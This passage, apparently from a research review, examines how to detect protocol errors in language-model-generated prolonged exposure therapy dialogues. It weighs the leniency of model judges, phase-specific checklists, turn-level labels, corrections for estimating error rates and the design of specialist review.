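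#### Leniency and missing information

The model judge in *Mind Companion* was also lenient. It gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.65, while the experts gave it 5.30, but it ranked the systems in the same order as the experts. If the rankings always matched, researchers could ignore the inflated scores and use the judge's ranking.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, studied a task closer to noticing an omission. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would recognise that information was missing, ask for it or avoid a confident answer. Four judges rated 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies as good. One independent clinician rated 52% as good and another 70%, so the judges were clearly more lenient than the first clinician but not the second. Counting only the cases where the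 deletion had removed clinical information, the gap between the judges and the human consensus grew from 21 to 29 percentage points.

Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favour models from their own company, even after he adjusted for each judge's general leniency. For GPT-5.5, this preference raised the probability of a favourable verdict by about ten percentage points. BN and colleagues' 2026 test of exposure replies could have the same problem, because all of its four therapist models except Qwen came from the same companies as its three judges.

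### The judge or the question?

One result suggests that model judges can find subtle errors. In their study of echoing between two models, Luo and Laban asked a judge a specific question, whether any message suited the partner's role better than the speaker's. Measured against human annotations, the judge had a precision of 0.974, meaning almost all its flags were correct, and a recall of 0.861, meaning it found 86% of the cases. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.914.

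These figures are less impressive than they look. Together with the reported agreement of 86%, they exactly match a sample of 50 conversations in which the humans found echoing in 43 and the judge flagged 38, 37 of them correctly. The judge's rate of 38 out of 50 is also its rate for the pairing with the most echoing, GPT-4o-mini with itself, so the test probably used only that pairing. In such a sample, flagging all 50 conversations without reading them would give an F1 of 0.925. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.55 for the judge, compared with 0.72 between the two human annotators in a separate sample.

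The results across all nine pairings are better evidence. With ordinary transcripts, the share of conversations the judge flagged was within 11 percentage points of the human figure for each pairing, although the human figures ranged from 9% to 82%. The judge could evidently distinguish pairings that echoed a lot from those that echoed little.

The judge did worse when the error was absent, with false alarms averaging 11% of conversations after the relabelling. Suppose 50 of 1,000 PE sessions contain a particular error, and a judge finds 86% of them but also flags 11% of the sound sessions. It would produce 43 correct flags and about 105 false ones. A specialist would have far fewer sessions to read, but the number of flags could not be used to calculate an error rate directly.

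#### The same judge with different questions

Kiuchi and colleagues' results show most clearly how much the question matters. The experts rated GPT-4-turbo higher with the structured prompt than with the minimal one, both overall and for partnership. The judges rated the same transcripts on both scales:

| Rater | Overall, minimal prompt | Overall, structured prompt | Partnership, minimal prompt | Partnership, structured prompt |
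|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 gave higher overall quality scores to the counsellor the experts rated worse, and Opus scored the two almost equally. Researchers therefore can't assume that a lenient judge will still rank counsellors correctly. On partnership, all four judges scored the minimally prompted counsellor lower, as the experts did, and Opus's averages almost matched the experts'. But this weakness hardly affected the judges' overall scores. The partnership scale came from a published coding manual, whereas Kiuchi and colleagues devised the overall scale themselves.

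In PE, Claude Sonnet's mid-exposure remark about shame similarly got full marks for appropriateness in BN and colleagues' 2026 test. The judge that noted the bad timing was evidently able to apply the rule, but the criterion didn't require it to.

#### Smaller questions, evidence first

In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) applied a 60-item fidelity scale to recordings of real CBT for people with psychosis. Two expert supervisors rated 30 hour-long sessions between them. On the ten they both rated, their kappa was 0.71, much better than the agreement among the psychiatrists or counsellors, who used broad five-point scales. Three open-weight models then rated the same transcripts, and the researchers varied the number of items in each request from six to all 60.

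Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got the best result when it rated six items at a time and was told to extract the relevant passages before deciding. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on items the supervisors passed and on items they failed, was 0.72. This was 0.67 when Qwen gave its verdict before explaining it, and 0.65 when it revised its ratings after criticism from a second model playing an expert supervisor. Extracting passages first also helped the larger of two Gemma models, but not the smaller.

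Guessing would score 0.5, so even the best judge made many mistakes. If those mistakes were spread evenly, it would have missed more than a quarter of the lapses. Pillai and colleagues also report that their method distinguished CBT conversations from supportive ones by the same therapist. This is much easier than finding one misplaced remark, because the supportive sessions weren't meant to contain CBT.

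A better question helps, but the judge still has to be capable, and extracting passages can't directly reveal something the therapist never said. The answer options also matter. On this CBT scale, a rater can record that the therapist appropriately included something, appropriately left it out or wrongly left it out. The scale has no code for something the therapist included but should have left out, such as an interpretation in the middle of an imaginal exposure.

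## Checks that look for the errors directly

Some treatment trials record things the therapist should have left out. The fidelity measure in *Restructuring Reward Mechanisms in Nicotine Addiction*, a study of a mindfulness-based treatment for smokers, listed proscribed behaviours, so a rater could record violations directly. In *Early Intervention after Rape to prevent post-traumatic stress symptoms (the EIR-study)*, therapists reported on adapted PE forms how much they had used components from outside the treatment. Recording outside components isn't enough to detect premature processing, which uses a component of PE at the wrong time, so a check for it has to establish the phase first.

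### A question for each error

Researchers could adapt the eleven-item checklist by specifying the phase each item belongs to. Processing the memory with the client would be required after the exposure and forbidden during it. Prompting for the present tense would apply only during the exposure.

Raters have to identify the phase of the session from explicit events, such as the therapist asking the client to close her eyes and begin, and later to open them. A rater who inferred the phase from the topic could miss premature processing, because an early interpretation makes the exposure sound like processing.

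In their 2026 paper on safety training, BN and colleagues proposed a test in which a model classifies whether a turn fits the specified phase (orientation, imaginal exposure or processing). They suggested taking the test material from *Thousand Voices*. Specialists would first have to mark the errors in that material, or every misplaced breathing exercise in the exposure dialogues would count as a correct example of exposure. Role drift and misapplied ratings also need separate questions, because both can occur in a turn that fits its phase.

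| Error | Input | Question for each turn | Evidence to record | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role drift by the therapist | Everything the client has said, including in earlier sessions | Does the therapist supply a fact, feeling or conclusion that should come from the client? | The therapist's words and the client's closest earlier statement, if any | The detail comes from an earlier session |
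| Role drift by the client | The client's profile and the dialogue so far | Does the client advise, reassure or plan the treatment? | The client's words and the question that led to them | The client reaches her own conclusion during processing |
| Premature processing | The phase, and the turns before and after | Does the reply lead the client out of a memory she should still be reliving? | The reply, signs that the exposure is still running, and what the client does next | Brief encouragement, or a justified decision to ease off |
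| Misapplied SUDS rating | Anchors, earlier ratings, the retelling and real times | Was a rating due, did the client choose it, and did the therapist use it properly? | The time since the last rating, who named the number, and what followed | A numb client gives a low number, and the therapist follows it up |

A turn can have more than one label, and the rater should be able to answer "can't tell". For example, if a script has no earlier sessions and the client's profile doesn't cover a detail the therapist mentions, nobody can tell whether the therapist already knew it.

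In the invented extract below, the woman from the car-crash example is retelling the crash. Minutes count from the start of the retelling, and she opens her eyes at minute 38. The therapist correctly asked for ratings at minutes 5 and 10.

| Minute | Client's words | Therapist's reply | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "I'm at the junction. My hand's on the radio." | "Your hand's on the radio. What happens next?" | No error | She supplied the detail |
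| 13 | "The van's right there." | "You're screaming." | Role drift | She hasn't mentioned screaming in this or any earlier session |
| 15 | "It hits us." | "You must be at ninety." | Misapplied SUDS rating; role drift | A rating was due, but he named the number |
| 16 | "Yes, ninety. I hate this." | "You're safe here. Stay with the image." | No error | He directs her back to the memory |
| 18 | "I should have been watching the road." | "You've carried that blame for far too long." | Premature processing | The retelling is still running, and he doesn't return her to it |
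| 27 | "We've stopped. It's quiet." | "What's your number?" | Misapplied SUDS rating | He missed the requests due at minutes 20 and 25 |
| 41 | "I keep thinking about the radio." | "What do you make of that now?" | No error | The exposure ended at minute 38 |

The record contains five errors in four replies. The therapist's last question is good practice at minute 41 but would have been premature processing at minute 18. His request at minute 27 is also properly worded, so a rater can identify the error only by checking the time. To find missing ratings, the rater has to go through the session a second time and check each point where one was due.

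Nobody appears to have published results for a check like this on PE dialogues, so the best guide to its accuracy is research on parts of the task.

### Locating the exposure

The work closest to PE locates the phases of a session. In *Fine-Tuning Large Audio-Language Models with LoRA for Precise Temporal Localization*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model that processes speech and text together, using recordings of 308 real PE sessions at Emory (216 for training, 45 for validation and 47 for the final test). The model located the start and end of the orientation, imaginal exposure and processing phases with an average error of 5.3 seconds.

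That result doesn't show that the model could time an exposure in a whole session, because the researchers gave it only a 30-second window around each boundary, whose position they already knew, and asked where in the window the boundary fell. They placed the boundary at random within the window, so always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 7.5 seconds. With 60-second windows, the model's error rose to about 10 seconds, compared with 15 for guessing the middle. With 120-second windows, it was at least 20, compared with 30. The model's error was therefore only about a third lower than that of guessing, and another method would first have to find the right half-minute of a new session.

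The reference times are also approximate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed them from the transcripts, and trained raters reviewed 30 sessions. They judged 94.4% of the times accurate to within 5 to 10 seconds, which is about the size of the model's own error. Elsewhere in the paper, the raters seem to have reviewed and corrected all the labels, so it is unclear how many sessions they checked.

Even with perfect phase boundaries, a reviewer could answer few of the questions in the table. In one of the paper's examples, the exposure runs from 106 to 2,124 seconds, or nearly 34 minutes, so the session passes the checklist item on length. If the therapist had interpreted the memory at minute 12, during the exposure, the labels wouldn't show it, because they give each phase only one start and one end. The researchers also excluded sessions without valid labels for all three phases, so their test can't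 show whether the model would detect that a therapist had skipped one.

Human raters also judge whether an element is present separately from how well it was delivered. *A randomized controlled dismantling trial of post-workshop consultation strategies* uses a fidelity measure for cognitive processing therapy (CPT), another treatment for PTSD, that rates adherence and competence separately. In *Cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder in first responders and veterans*, an independent expert reviewed 21 sessions and found that the therapists had delivered every essential component, but their average competence rating was 5.33 out of 7.

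### Labelling single turns

Viranda and colleagues checked each reply by their voice assistant for drift, meaning a departure from the session's protocol. Three annotators coded 60 sessions, containing 578 assistant turns, and used their disagreements to refine the written definitions. GPT-5.4-mini then applied the definitions, with four worked examples for each type of session. One type of drift was an action that the session didn't allow, such as moving from assessment into unsolicited help. This resembles premature processing, because the action might be acceptable in another session.

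In an audit of 12 new sessions, human annotators marked 30 turns as drift. The model flagged 15 of them and no other turns. It was better at detecting whether the assistant had delivered a required component, with a kappa of 0.72.

The model did less well on 36 other sessions. Its average drift rate was close to the human average, but its ratings of how much each session had drifted agreed only weakly with the human ratings (intraclass correlation 0.22). A check can evidently produce a plausible average while misjudging individual sessions.

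Rating turns separately causes false alarms when a therapist needs several turns to complete an intervention. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (Riachi, Kamber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which trainees talk to a simulated patient and a model scores how well each reply fits acceptance and commitment therapy. The two psychologists who tried it found the feedback too narrow when a reply only prepared for a later step. In prolonged exposure, "Let's slow down there" could look like an attempt to calm the client until the therapist follows it with "What do you see?"

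Riachi and colleagues compared six models' ratings of 49 transcripts with a human supervisor's. GPT-4o mini came closest, with an average error of 6.12 points on a scale from −36 to 36 and a rank correlation of 0.57. But the supervisor rated whole sessions, so these figures don't measure whether the model judged individual replies correctly. *TherapyGym* (2026) also has experts rate whole dialogues. They score simulated CBT conversations from 0 to 6 on eleven skills and mark four safety problems as present or absent. These scores can help compare therapist models, but they don't identify which reply went wrong.

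#### Ten therapist moves

Labels for single turns have been tested better in general therapy. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) defines ten therapist "moves", such as asking for information, interpreting and teaching a skill. A turn can contain several moves, and moves are defined by their function, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge. Working independently, five licensed psychologists who hadn't helped to design the moves labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions of CBT and related treatments.

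Average agreement between the psychologists was 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. A DeepSeek model labelled each turn five times and took the majority verdict. Its agreement with the psychologists was 0.644, slightly higher than their agreement with each other. But the results varied greatly between moves. The last column below gives each move's place in imaginal exposure under the PE protocol, which Baldo and colleagues didn't study.

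| Move | Agreement between psychologists | Agreement with the classifier | Place in imaginal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0.710 | 0.761 | Yes, if it leads into the memory |
| Shared understanding, including reflection and validation | 0.652 | 0.674 | Only brief comments |
| Skill building, such as a breathing exercise | 0.592 | 0.670 | Normally none |
| Interpretation | 0.454 | 0.539 | Wait for processing |
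| Challenge | 0.335 | 0.467 | Wait for processing |

Of these five moves, interpretation and challenge matter most for premature processing, but the psychologists agreed least on them. A rule that prohibited only those two would also miss some errors. "That's a really powerful insight" would probably count as validation, which PE allows in small amounts. The labels are useful for a first sort, but a rater would still have to judge where the remark leads the client.

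Baldo and colleagues describe what therapists do and deliberately don't judge whether it is right. They found that models asked far more questions than human therapists and rarely taught skills unless a human therapist had already started an exercise. In PE, such a difference could be a fault in one phase and good practice in another.

### Checking while the dialogue is being written

The same labels can guide a model before it replies. Baldo and colleagues turned each move into a tool that the model could call before writing the next line. This roughly halved the average difference between the models' mix of moves and the human therapists' mix. Describing the moves in the prompt had little effect. The researchers also generated four replies at each point in the human sessions. The chance that at least one used the human therapist's move rose from 55% to 63%.

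For PE, human therapists' average mix of techniques would be the wrong target, because a good therapist interprets very little during the exposure and may interpret more freely afterwards. A developer could instead remove the tools for interpreting, challenging and teaching skills until the client opens her eyes. The model might still write an interpretation after choosing the inquiry tool, so the developer would also need to check the reply.

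Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, describe overit, a chatbot that guides people through four phases: describing the breakup, examining a belief about it, considering alternatives, and summing up. At every turn, overit calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice. One call writes the reply, using general instructions, the conversation, the user's questionnaire answers and the instructions for the current phase only. The other is a separate checker that reads the last three exchanges and checks five milestones, such as whether the user has identified a core limiting belief.

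The conversation moves to the next phase mainly according to the number of turns, up to 18, but it can't leave the second phase until the user has identified a belief. The researchers separated the calls because models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them. They also expected that a model told to both validate and challenge the user would fall back on validation.

Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to a survey alone. Among the 171 who answered a week later, chatbot users reported an average fall of 9.2 points on a breakup distress scale, compared with 3.7 for the others. The researchers didn't report how well the chatbot kept to its phases, and the comparison group had no conversation, so the trial can't show whether the two-call design helped.

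A PE checker would also need more than the last three exchanges. Those might be enough to spot a misplaced interpretation, but not to tell whether the client had supplied a detail much earlier. In overit, the checker also runs alongside the call that writes the reply, so it can't stop a bad one. In a generated script, no client is waiting, so the software could check each therapist line before adding it to the dialogue, where later lines might repeat its errors. If the line contained an error, the model could rewrite it using an instruction that specifies the error, much like the targeted corrections that slowed persona drift in simulated students.

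### From flags to an error rate

A check that makes mistakes can still help researchers estimate how common an error is. Pillai and colleagues had expert ratings for 30 sessions of CBT for psychosis and only model ratings for another 288. They used prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's average using the sessions that experts have rated:

corrected rate = model's rate on the unrated sessions + (experts' rate − model's rate on the rated sessions)

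Suppose a model flags premature processing in 15% of 900 simulated sessions. Specialists then read a random sample of 100 other sessions and find the error in 5, while the model flags 14 of the same 100. The model therefore overcounts by 9 percentage points in that sample, and the corrected rate is 15% − 9% = 6%. The margin of error would be at least six percentage points, so the true rate could be from almost zero to about 12%. To narrow that range, specialists would have to read more sessions or the model would have to agree with them more often.

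Pillai and colleagues found that the correction was only about one percentage point for their preferred setup, a small Qwen model that extracted evidence before deciding. The correction was small because the model's mistakes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Its agreement with the experts on individual items was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.71 between the two experts. The largest model they tested, from Google's Gemma family, gave verdicts that were too generous by 24 to 28 percentage points when the verdict came before the explanation. The researchers chose their setup using the same 30 sessions, so it may do less well on new ones.

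They also tested whether the scores followed the treatment's timetable. The manual reserves social skills training for weeks 7 and 8, and the average score for it rose from 1.30 out of 6 in the earlier weeks to about 3.22 in those two. PE allows a similar test, because hotspot work should begin around the fifth session and not in the first exposure. This test requires no error labels, but it can detect only large changes in what therapists do.

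### What expert review needs

All these checks depend on sound human labels. Reviewers should be PE specialists, because therapists from other traditions may have good reasons to prefer a comment that PE prohibits. Reviewers also need written definitions that cover false alarms as well as errors. BN and colleagues described their own examples differently in two versions of one paper. A written rule on whether a badly timed reflection counts as role drift or premature processing would have prevented at least part of the inconsistency.

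At least two specialists should then rate the same sessions without discussing them. BN and colleagues relied on a single psychotherapist's review of existing annotations, which is a weaker check because the annotations can influence the reviewer.

Clinical trials offer practical models. For *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions*, five raters received ten hours of training and assessed a randomly chosen fifth of the recorded sessions. Two raters scored 13 of the recordings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77. In *Effectiveness of In Virtuo Exposure and Response Prevention Treatment*, two trained raters who didn't know the patient's status in the study listened to three recordings per patient, one each from the beginning, middle and end of treatment. Researchers should sample simulated PE across the course of treatment in the same way, because the correct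 procedure changes from session to session.

Researchers should also report chance-corrected agreement separately for each error. One earlier study of the CPT fidelity measure found that two raters agreed on 97% of adherence items. That is less impressive if nearly every answer is "yes". Two raters who each ticked "yes" at random for 95% of the items would agree about 90.5% of the time, and 97% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.68. The problem is worse for rare errors, since two raters can agree on almost every turn and still disagree on every turn that either of them marked as an error.

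Researchers should mix real sessions with simulated ones without telling the raters which is which. Otherwise, a rater who expects mistakes from a model may judge its therapist more harshly. Hiding the source wouldn't be enough in PE, because the real sessions in BN and colleagues' comparison had much longer turns. Researchers could choose real and simulated passages of similar length from the same phase, as long as raters could also consult the rest of the session. They should then ask the raters to guess the source of each session and report how often they were right, because the blinding would have failed if most guesses were correct.

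### How often human therapists depart from protocol

Real sessions are needed partly because human therapists don't follow protocols perfectly either. Psychologists use the term "therapist drift" for when a clinician follows an established treatment only in part. This differs from role drift because a therapist can leave out half the treatment without doing any of the client's work.

Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison Between Clinical Guidelines and Real-World Treatment Data*, examined 17,607 routine sessions by 322 American therapists to see how often the therapist asked the client for a summary at the end, a simple step advised in many behavioural treatments. Software searched the last fifth of each session for phrases such as "What's your take home message from today?", and two psychologists checked 682 possible cases. Only 54 sessions, or 0.3%, contained a summary.

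The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the search could have missed unusual wording. The therapists were also free to choose their treatment, so leaving out the summary didn't always break a protocol. Most of the researchers worked for the company whose software recorded the sessions, and that company has an interest in showing that therapists need monitoring. Still, these limits can hardly explain why nearly every session lacked a summary. In a survey that Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues cite, 32% of therapists said they had removed components from established treatments, most often the session summary.

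Therapists in a supervised trial did far better. *Phase-based treatment versus immediate trauma-focused treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder* involved 27 experienced psychologists who received training, supervision every two months and individual feedback on their first recordings. The researchers rated 15% of the sessions. On average, therapists carried out 98% of the interventions well in STAIR, a skills-based treatment, and 14.45 of 15 steps in EMDR, a trauma treatment that uses eye movements.

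The contrast is too large to support a single "human" standard for simulated therapists. Supervision probably explains part of it, but the studies also measured different things in different treatments. A simulated PE session could reasonably look poor compared with a supervised trial but respectable compared with routine care, so researchers should state which comparison they are making.

Both studies mainly checked whether therapists did what they were supposed to do. Neither counted how often a therapist interpreted too early, supplied part of a client's memory or suggested a distress rating. The Emory recordings would be a good place to start counting these errors, though therapists at a centre that trains others in PE may follow the protocol more closely than most.
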